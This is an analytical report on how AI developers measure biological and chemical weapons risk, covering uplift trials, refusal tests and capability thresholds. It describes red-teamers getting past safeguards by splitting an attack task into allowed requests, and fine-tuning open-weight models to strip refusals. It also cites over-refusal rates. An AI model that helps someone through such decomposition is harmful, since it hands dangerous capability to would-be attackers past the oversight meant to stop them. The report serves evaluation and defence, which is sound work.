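People working without the model could use an ordinary search engine. To measure how much the model helped people create a plan, the team compared Group C's plans with Group B's plans and Group A's first-day plans. To measure how much it helped people revise a plan, the team compared Group A's second-day plans with the same people's first-day plans.

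In the revision comparison, part of any improvement could have come from extra time rather than the model. After the six-hour first session, Group A had four more hours to revise its plans with the model, and no group revised its plans without it. The comparison for creating a plan doesn't have this problem, because everyone in it had a single session.

At least two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan. The technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage from 0 to 10 and estimated its chance of success. The operational experts, who had backgrounds in terrorism research, the military, intelligence or policing, estimated the chances that the authorities would intervene and that the non-scientific parts would succeed. If two ratings differed too much, another expert joined. The graders did not know who had used the model, and staff removed stray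 references to it from the plans.

Amazon's rule for "material uplift" was that at least one measure had to meet two requirements in both the plan-creation and plan-revision comparisons.

1. The difference had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of tests.
2. The improvement had to equal at least 10% of the measure's scale.

The correction is necessary because a study that tests many measures will find some differences by luck. Amazon used the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold for each would be 0.25%. The second requirement is an improvement of one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or 10 percentage points on an estimated probability.

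This rule is strict, so a false alarm is unlikely, but it could miss an important increase. If a model raised the estimated chance of success from 1% to 5%, the chance would be five times as high, but the increase of 4 percentage points would be too small to count.

| Domain | Participants in groups A, B and C | Output rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45, 47, 45 | 69% | No |
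| Biological | 45, 45, 49 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 43, 42, 35 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45, 44, 46 | 26% | No |

Only the radiological domain met the rule. Its clearest gains were in the technical scores of plans that participants created with the model from the start. In the chemical domain, revised plans came close to the threshold on operational measures but showed no technical uplift. Gupta and colleagues also report that in at least one domain the two comparisons produced significant changes in opposite directions, so a study that made only one comparison could have reached the wrong conclusion.

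The chemical and radiological rows show again that work done with a model can be good without the model providing material uplift. Experts rated almost the same share of output as expert-level in both domains, but only one showed material uplift. The expert-level rating can't measure uplift because it covers only work done with the model and has no comparison group.

Amazon also checked how reliable the plans were, and the choice of threshold and graders had a large effect on the result. The team compared the experts' estimates with the share of known past plots that had got as far as using a weapon, which was 55% for chemical plots, 26% for biological plots and 7% for radiological plots. Plans made with the model averaged 11%, 7% and 23% respectively. Only the radiological plans exceeded their threshold, and their 23% would have fallen below the other two.

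Amazon used the lower of two averages, one from technical experts and one from operational experts. For biological plans, the technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% and the operational experts put it at 19.6%. The threshold was 4%, so the plans fell short of it, though they would have exceeded it on the operational experts' figure. When two panels' estimates differ by a factor of more than seven, the result depends as much on the panels as on the model.

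Some of the paper's counts do not agree. The group sizes add up to 531, not 527, a gap too small to affect the findings. The paper also lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78, but gives a total of 67. The 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts were probably the same people, since the paper says those two panels largely overlapped, and counting them once gives 67.

After the study, Amazon added training examples for the areas where the model had given uplift and updated its content moderation system. Gupta and colleagues report that the mitigated model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it with the same framework. They give no scores or participant numbers for the retest, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvement was or whether the retest was big enough to detect a remaining effect. The model could also have learned to withhold help it was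 still able to give. That would still be an improvement for users of Amazon's product, as long as the safeguards hold.

### Another model as the baseline

Reflection AI used a different baseline for Beam, the open-weight model whose refusal scores appear above. The company judges "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds beyond what comparable open-weight models already make possible. It therefore compared Beam with Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and had no group that worked without a model.

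The trial had 20 participants with no background in science or engineering, ten for each model. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a dangerous biological task and could use only their assigned model. Reflection gave the models false names, so participants didn't know which one they had. This blinding is an advantage of comparing two models, since both groups know they have AI help and neither has an obvious reason to feel disadvantaged. Nemesys Insights helped write a rubric of 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, and one expert used it to grade every plan.

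| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One participant in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would be about 1.1. Reflection calls the difference evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, but acknowledges that it is not statistically significant. A difference that depends so heavily on one unusual participant does not support even a cautious ranking of the two models.

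Refusals could also have affected the comparison. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's restricted prompts, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If Beam refused requests during the trial, its low score would partly reflect refusal training rather than ability.

Reflection concludes that neither model gives material uplift to novices. The trial can't establish this in the usual sense because it doesn't show what the participants would have achieved with the internet. Still, if scores can't fall below zero, the average gain from using a model can't exceed its users' average score, which was tiny for Beam in this sample. But ten people are too few to rule out rare successes.

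The same report contains an example of the gap Ho and Berg describe. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models and about twice the 31% reference score for human experts. Yet nine of the ten novices who used Beam scored zero on their plans. Either the novices couldn't get the knowledge out of the model, or the plans required something the test didn't cover.

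Comparing Beam with another model is still useful for deciding whether to release it. If Kimi K3 remains free to download and is at least as helpful as Beam, publishing Beam may change little for an attacker who already has access to Kimi K3. A comparison with an internet baseline would instead measure how much risk the two models create together.

Using the latest rival model as the baseline is risky because the baseline changes with each release. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each model raises a novice's chance of success by 1 percentage point over the one before. Each developer could truthfully report a negligible marginal risk, but the fifth model would give an uplift of 5 points over the internet that existed before the first. A developer that compares its model only with other models would miss that total. Adding a third group with no model would reveal it, and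 would also show whether participants could have done just as well without either model.

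## What have uplift studies found for novices and for trained scientists?

Language models help novices a great deal with biology tasks done at a computer. It is still unclear whether they help novices in a laboratory. Most of the evidence about trained scientists is expert judgement rather than trials.

The first trials, published in 2024, found no statistically significant uplift. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 small teams planned a biological attack as an exercise. Some had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans, and the difference in scores was far from significant (p = 0.64, where significance at the 5% level requires p < 0.05). The teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the trial could not separate the models' capability from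 the effect of their refusals. The trial was also too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some university biology. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. The experts' larger gain might mean that a model is most useful to people who can already judge its answers, but with gains this uncertain, the difference could easily be due to chance.

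Anthropic, by contrast, reported that in its 2025 planning trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. The internet group averaged 25%, so the Opus 4 group averaged about 63%. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift in these trials notable and cite it as one reason for the stricter safeguards on Opus 4, but they also call samples of eight to ten people extremely small. The score measured how much of a grading rubric a plan satisfied, not its probability of success. Anthropic wrote that even the best plan in an earlier trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

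### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues' study, which produced the 4.16-fold figure quoted earlier, had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, each did one long coding or design task and were usually assigned at random to work with or without models. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours. Participants working with models could use several different ones.

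Four of the task sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three. These novices had done little or no complex laboratory work. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores.

Models often did better alone than when novices used them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives figures for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Novices must therefore have rejected or failed to obtain many correct answers. Uplift on such a test could rise quickly if people learned to trust the model more. The test would then be less informative about people, because a participant who copies every answer gets the model's score without learning anything.

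The 4.16 ratio is also measured from a low starting point. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts average accuracy at 5% without models and 17% with them. Those figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published 4.16 probably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people or tasks. The gain is large by either ratio, but novices with models still got most of the work wrong.

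The study's design makes the precise size of the ratio less certain than its direction. Results on six of the eight task sets, the written and multiple-choice ones, depend on just ten people, however many questions each answered. Participants also knew whether they had AI. A few found some of the questions online, so the team stopped collecting data early on one question set. These problems could not plausibly account for the whole effect.

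### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to lessons written for METR by the organiser of a later laboratory trial. It was unclear whether a novice could use the model's knowledge to get results in a laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025 to test this, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the results.

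The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen biology requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the supplies they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

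The team's preregistered main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without them (6.6%).

| | Zhang and colleagues | Active Site's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Questions and design tasks at a computer | Hands-on tasks in a laboratory |
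| Longest time allowed | 13 hours for one task | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with models | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The two ratios measure different things, so the studies don't contradict each other. The same people could do much better on a written problem without doing any better in the lab.

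Some of the laboratory results did favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025), but that was one of several comparisons, so it could be due to chance. When the team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. These 21 results are weaker evidence than independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step must also have completed the earlier ones.

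The team then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis it had not planned in advance. From this model, the team estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The interval in the table has the same upper limit by coincidence, since it comes from a separate calculation using only the main result. The pooled estimate suggests that a modest benefit is likely, no benefit is possible, and an average fourfold gain is very unlikely for models of that period.

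Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models helped less, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### What the trial could have detected

So few people finished that the difference between 5.2% with models and 6.6% without is weak evidence for or against uplift. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

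Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The standard formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of people each group needs:

n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model, p₂ is the rate with it, and p̄ is the average of the two. The value of z_α is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level that looks only for an increase, and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. If p₁ is 6.6% and p₂ is 22%, the formula gives about 63 people per group. A common correction for small counts raises this to about 75 and brings the formula closer to the exact test the team used.

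With 76 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial could reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to about 22%, more than a threefold increase, but had a good chance of missing a much smaller one.

The team's own calculation is slightly more favourable but leads to the same conclusion. It gives a trial of this size a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, or 58 more successes per 1,000 such people.

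The test was weaker than the organisers had planned because fewer novices finished than almost everyone expected. The organisers chose the sample size assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, and a group of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. A future trial could avoid the problem by running longer or by first measuring the baseline in a larger pilot. An earlier pilot with ten participants also found no significant difference, but it was too small to be conclusive.

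### Where the novices went wrong

Some people took the results as evidence that biology depends on hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to find out which was right. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the laboratory notebooks.

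They concentrated on the DNA-assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. Both choices can be made at a computer, so a good model should help. Many participants requested several fragments, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted these people among the 56 of 60 requesters who asked for the correct materials. Since only 12 people succeeded, hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle.

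| Stage of the task | People remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right fragments in their last attempt | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 used the wrong fragments or method, and 17 failed after making workable choices. Among those who reached the hands-on stage with a workable approach, 41% succeeded, compared with the 21% that the original coding implied. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that wrong advice from the models explains part of the low uplift.

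The 41% probably overstates how easy the hands-on work was, because the people who made the right choices may also have been more careful or more skilled at lab work. Some wrong choices may have been the participants' mistakes rather than the models'. Even so, the reanalysis is strong evidence against treating the trial as a test of manual skill alone.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but novices need more than correct advice, and only another trial can show how much difference it makes.

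Researchers still disagree about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues that finding instructions was never the hard part. Biologists learn through repeated failure under an experienced mentor, and students may need more than 50 attempts even to learn to move small amounts of liquid accurately. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) respond in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

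In Active Site's study, more than half of the participants without models learned to grow cells in eight weeks. Experts had expected this to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, so the result supports Jia and colleagues. But participants found videos more helpful than any model, which fits Olvera's view that people learn this work by watching. Very few participants in either group completed the whole sequence, even though the organisers had supplied the laboratory and materials.

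### Why trained scientists are harder to study

Most uplift trials recruit novices, partly because many more people lack the relevant skills than have them. But a model can add more risk by helping a small number of skilled people, even if it multiplies their chances of success by less. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 novices try to make a weapon and a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.001% to 0.003%. This triples their chances but adds only 0.2 expected successes. If the model also raises the chance of success for each of 20 trained teams from 5% to 10%, it doubles their chances and adds one expected success.

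A small trial, which observes individuals or small teams for a few hours or days, can't represent a funded weapons programme. Such a programme may employ specialists in several fields for years, with its own laboratories and the money to repeat failed experiments. Scientists with the rarest skills are also hard to recruit for trials, and they differ so much from one another that who happens to be assigned to each group can affect the results more than the model does.

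A trial with few expert teams can detect only a large effect. Suppose a developer recruits 16 teams and gives eight of them a model. If none of the teams without the model succeeds, at least four of the eight with it would have to succeed for the result to be significant at the 5% level, even in a test that looks only for an increase. Plans for a novel weapon are also harder to grade than plans for a known one, because graders have no record of what has worked before.

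Researchers have tested trained scientists on written tasks in controlled trials. Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as an internet-only group on a virus reconstruction task. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes another trial of experts, with average scores of 0.64 with models and 0.37 without, although graders found none of the plans fully workable. In Kevin Esvelt's *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), however, biologists with graduate training who used models did slightly worse at predicting the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard, though the difference was not significant. False information from the models had misled some of them.

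Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of uplift for trained scientists. The closest evidence is a suggestion from the novice trial's team that experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions. If so, the novices' results would underestimate how much the same models could help a trained scientist.

Knowledge doesn't always make a model easier to use, however. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND team tested whether seven models could choose and operate specialist biology software, which normally requires expertise. Many of the models scored around 80% on questions about which tool performed a given function, but they did worse when the question described a realistic project. The team also varied the amount of biological detail in the prompts to imitate users with different levels of knowledge,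 but more detail did not reliably help. Commercial models refused many of the riskier requests, so the results partly measure refusals. The study also had no human participants, so it could not compare people's performance with and without a model.

Trained people may also gain most from help outside their own specialty. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but could have killed many more with better planning. Most evaluations focus more on whether a model can help someone make a weapon than on whether it can help with the logistics of an attack. Amazon's study of written plans did include operational graders, but it excluded trained participants.

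### What developers measure instead

To measure uplift for trained actors, developers mostly rely on expert red teaming, in which specialists work with a model on a difficult problem and other specialists judge the result. Some exercises also estimate time saved, which is useful because a capable team might eventually succeed without AI, so the model's main effect may be to speed up the work.

The newest example is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026 and quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The exercise had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. In both scenarios, most of the 16 participants said they could not have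 completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

Assuming eight-hour working days, doing 15 days of work in 16 hours would be a speed-up of about 7.5 times, but nobody did the work without the model to check the 15-day estimate. Saving 13 days on a plan also doesn't bring a weapon 13 days closer if the plan is unworkable, and no submission for this or any earlier model scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

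OpenAI has moved further towards testing what a model can do by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of OpenAI's exploratory tests. In the first, the model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the second, it has to invent new computational methods in biology. The third, from the company Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms the model can carry out. These tests are closer to professional research than a question set is, and good performance would be a reason for concern, but they still lack a human baseline.

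### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 is mainly about well-resourced teams making novel weapons, for which the company regards rare expertise as the limiting factor. A model reaches CB-2 if it can do the job of people with that expertise.

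In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for previous models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors."

Those two findings are compatible, because a model can speed up a team of experts without being able to replace the member with the rarest skills. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 without its safeguards would have helped trained actors a great deal. Someone who learned only that the model was below CB-2 could easily assume that it offered them little.

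In July, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2. It did the same for Mythos 5.1 in September, holding the CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty." The biology experts' median rating of 2 out of 4 for Mythos 5.1 is consistent with useful help that falls short of replacing an expert. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model released in June, got a milder assessment. Anthropic judged, again with uncertainty, that it gave limited uplift to people who otherwise could not make such weapons.

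The definition of the second threshold changed during this period. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the company's policy changes. The June and September findings may therefore not rest on exactly the same definition, so they may not form a single trend.

Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 either. Thezvi agrees with that decision but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed it. The objection is a good one, because without a number set in advance, each model can be a little more capable than the last and still fall below the threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether the company is applying a fixed standard. Human exercises may be particularly poor at revealing a sudden improvement, since each involves a few teams and a few days. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1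 decision, MCNAIR found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, several models earlier.

A finding that a model has CB-1 capabilities can be consistent with the laboratory trial, which found no significant gain for novices. The trial used models from mid-2025, while the 2026 cards concern much stronger ones. CB-1 also covers people with a basic technical background, who may know more than the trial's participants did. And a company that can't rule out a capability can treat the model as having it, as a precaution. CB-1 is Anthropic's judgement from many kinds of evidence, rather than a measured success rate.

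### Government testing and real cases

Governments can test some things that companies can't, because their staff may have access to classified knowledge about past weapons programmes and can compare models from competing developers. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This finding is about what the models can do and doesn't measure uplift.

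Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the institute also tested Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR and the company Frontier Design. The article discusses this testing in connection with unsafe behaviour by the model, so it is weak evidence that outsiders examined the biological findings. Britain is now expanding its work on biology with a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The money should allow for larger studies than any single developer has run, but the lab will need strong guarantees of independence because it depends so heavily on the companies whose models it assesses.

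Actual misuse could in principle provide more direct evidence about trained actors. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The company described five biological cases. In the opinion piece *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson takes the cases seriously and points out that the users had tried to hide their identities and get around the safeguards.

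Experts disagreed about what the cases meant. Wain-Hobson quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, who had seen no example that would have been impossible without AI but thought the models made such work accessible to more people. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said it was impossible to determine whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. The cases are evidence that people with scientific training seek this kind of help, which no trial with recruited volunteers can show. Nobody knows how far the same scientists would have got without Claude, so the cases do not establish uplift.

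In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra explains that researchers can't test a model's effect on the whole path from obtaining materials to releasing a weapon, so they rely on "snapshots" of particular stages. These now include two sizeable controlled studies of novices, but the evidence on trained scientists consists mainly of small written exercises and other experts' estimates.

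## Can a model pass one test and fail the other, and how are the two combined?

A model can pass one test and fail the other. A model with a lot of dangerous knowledge can refuse almost every forbidden request and so pass a refusal test, even though an uplift study of its helpful-only version would find a large effect. A model with little useful knowledge can fail the refusal test while an uplift study finds little effect. Developers combine the tests by measuring what a model can do, adding safeguards if it can do too much, and then estimating how hard those safeguards are to get past.

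| | Refuses forbidden requests | Answers forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|
| Able to help with a weapon | Risk depends on how well the safeguards hold | Risk is highest, for anyone with access |
| Unable to help with a weapon | Risk is low, but refusals may block legitimate work | Risk is low, but the model breaks its developer's policy |

### Ability and refusal together

In Anthropic's refusal test, Claude Fable 5.1 gave no help with the requested harm in 99.53% of replies on claude.ai, and in 94.67% without the site's safety instructions. Yet Anthropic treats the underlying model as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The refusal result is reassuring, but someone who gets past the safeguards could still get that help.

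Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.20% and 96.67% on the same refusal test, close to Fable 5.1's results, but Anthropic judged that it gave only limited uplift. The refusal scores alone therefore don't show which model is more dangerous. If a model can't help with a weapon, its refusals add little safety, and each legitimate request it declines leaves a user without help. Sonnet 5 declined 1.54% of acceptable requests on claude.ai, more than four times Fable 5.1's 0.34%.

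A helpful-only version of a strong model can help with weapons and answers nearly everything, so it would do badly on both tests. The public could get something similar if a developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if someone stole them, or if the safeguards failed. Companies also relax some safeguards for vetted scientists, and the risk then depends on the vetting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested building on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous biological material, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, reprinted from the Financial Times.

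Models that answer restricted prompts but can't give useful help are often old or small. SecureBio found many old or small models among those that rarely refused its restricted prompts, though its test didn't measure how useful their answers were. A model that answers but can't help would badly fail a refusal test, while an uplift study would find little or no effect. The developer still has a reason to fix the refusals, because users may later give the model better tools or train it further.

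A model's ability to help also depends on the user and the weapon. Amazon's model gave material uplift for radiological plans but not for chemical ones, and a model that can't help a beginner may still help a specialist. A developer that places its model in one cell of the table should therefore specify which users and which task it tested.

### When refusal scores mislead

A harmful project usually includes a lot of ordinary work. If someone asks only for the ordinary parts, a model can follow its policy in every reply and still contribute to the project.

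Anthropic's September system card contains an example from cybersecurity. Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on publicly documented software flaws, and sent it more than 6,500 requests. They reported 11 possible failures of the safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that in ten of the 11 cases, the testers had split the task into requests that its policy allows. Only four of those ten sessions produced a working attack, and all four needed help from a second, less capable model.

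The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective, so a refusal test that used such requests would have missed the problem. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little uplift, but it reports no comparison. The result can't transfer directly to biology, where the user would still have to do the laboratory work.

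Tests of whole conversations can catch some of these cases. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor in severe scenarios where the harm becomes clear from the broader context instead of an explicit request. This helps only if the relevant context is in the conversation, so a model can't account for questions the same person has asked another company's chatbot.

Refusal scores are also a poor guide to the risk from open-weight models. People who download a model can train it further to reduce its refusals, and they don't have to run the developer's filters or pass its account checks. An uplift study of a helpful-only version comes closer to measuring what a determined user could get from the model, because the refusal score applies only to the model as published. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in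 capability. If weapons-related ability follows the same pattern, which is uncertain, refusals by the best closed models may delay access to that ability by only a few months.

A refusal score can exaggerate the danger of a weak model, because the model may answer forbidden requests without giving any useful help, as the StrongREJECT study found with jailbreaks. Suppose a developer trains a weak model to answer 5% of forbidden weapons requests, down from 60%. The refusal score improves greatly, but the weapons risk hasn't changed if the answers never helped anyone.

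### What uplift studies leave out

Many uplift studies test a helpful-only version of the model that the public can't access, so their results can overstate how much the product would help an ordinary user.

Results from a helpful-only model can also understate the finished model's ability. Anthropic's red teamers found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans, guessed some figures and made scaling errors. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the finished model too, but suggests they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one. Removing refusals may therefore affect a model's competence as well as its willingness to answer, so a developer should check that the version it tests is as competent as the one it releases.

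Even an accurate test of a helpful-only model doesn't measure how strong the safeguards are. Studies of deployed models can reveal something about safeguards, and most participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive answers. But those participants were volunteers in an approved study, so their experience doesn't show how long a product with account bans and monitoring would hold up against someone determined to misuse it.

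### A dispute between two standards

In April 2026, biosecurity experts and AI companies disagreed publicly about whether a set of chatbot replies was dangerous. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) described more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had discussed obtaining, making or spreading biological agents. Many of the examples came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. (The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI denies the claims.)

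The microbiologist David Relman tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company and said it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Another scientist asked Google's Deep Research, which writes long reports, for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and it produced 8,000 words. The scientist said the instructions were partly wrong but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

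Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. OpenAI's spokesperson said one conversation did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm." Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. Google said its biologists had judged the information in Esvelt's conversations to be public and harmless.

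The experts mainly objected that the models should not have given these replies, which is the standard behind a refusal test. The companies defended the replies by saying they provided no uplift. Both sides could be right, because a model can break a sensible rule without giving anyone a useful new ability.

In one of the conversations, ChatGPT declined to model the spread of biological material because the information would be too easy to misuse, then modelled the spread of pollen over a city anyway. One such case is enough to show that a safeguard is unreliable. But the experts probed the models repeatedly and chose which conversations to share, so nobody can calculate an answer rate from them.

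The companies had the harder claim to support, because denying uplift requires a baseline. Google came closest to providing one when it said the information was public. But a chatbot can still save time by collecting scattered information, and Relman's experience suggests it has another advantage over a search engine, because it may raise points the user didn't know to look for. None of the companies' replies in the article mentioned a comparison with people working without the model.

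Google also said that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one about the virus. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means Google was using the refusal standard to improve its product while the companies used the uplift standard to defend the replies.

The disagreement was partly about who the user might be. The New York Times showed the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought some of the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, because they may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all but was concerned about experienced users. A reply with "not enough detail to cause harm" in a beginner's hands could therefore still be enough for a specialist who lacked only the detail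 it contained.

Police in Gujarat, India, arrested a physician and accused him of trying to extract the toxin ricin for a terrorist attack. A lead investigator said that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI responded that, according to public reports, he had looked for information already available online. The case is evidence that people with harmful aims use these tools, but it doesn't establish how far he would have got without them.

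The two standards can also favour different product designs. When the newspaper's reporters asked Claude about a crop pathogen, it refused and suggested switching to an older version, which then answered in detail. Sanderford said this was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. The Irish Times reports that by September Anthropic was applying a similar approach to its public Fable model, passing most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8. The handover fails the refusal standard whenever the older model answers a forbidden request, but it could be a good compromise under the uplift standard if that model adds little to what people can already do. Anthropic would need to measure the older model's uplift to show this.

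### From ability to remaining risk

Developers usually test capabilities first, because a model without dangerous capabilities doesn't need strong safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe). A developer can use capability tests to argue that the model is unable to cause the harm. If the model has dangerous capabilities, the developer instead has to argue that its safeguards are adequate, using the results of attempts to break them.

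Anthropic's September system card uses both arguments. For known weapons, the company assumes that the model is capable and relies on safeguards. For novel weapons, it argues mainly that the model isn't capable enough.

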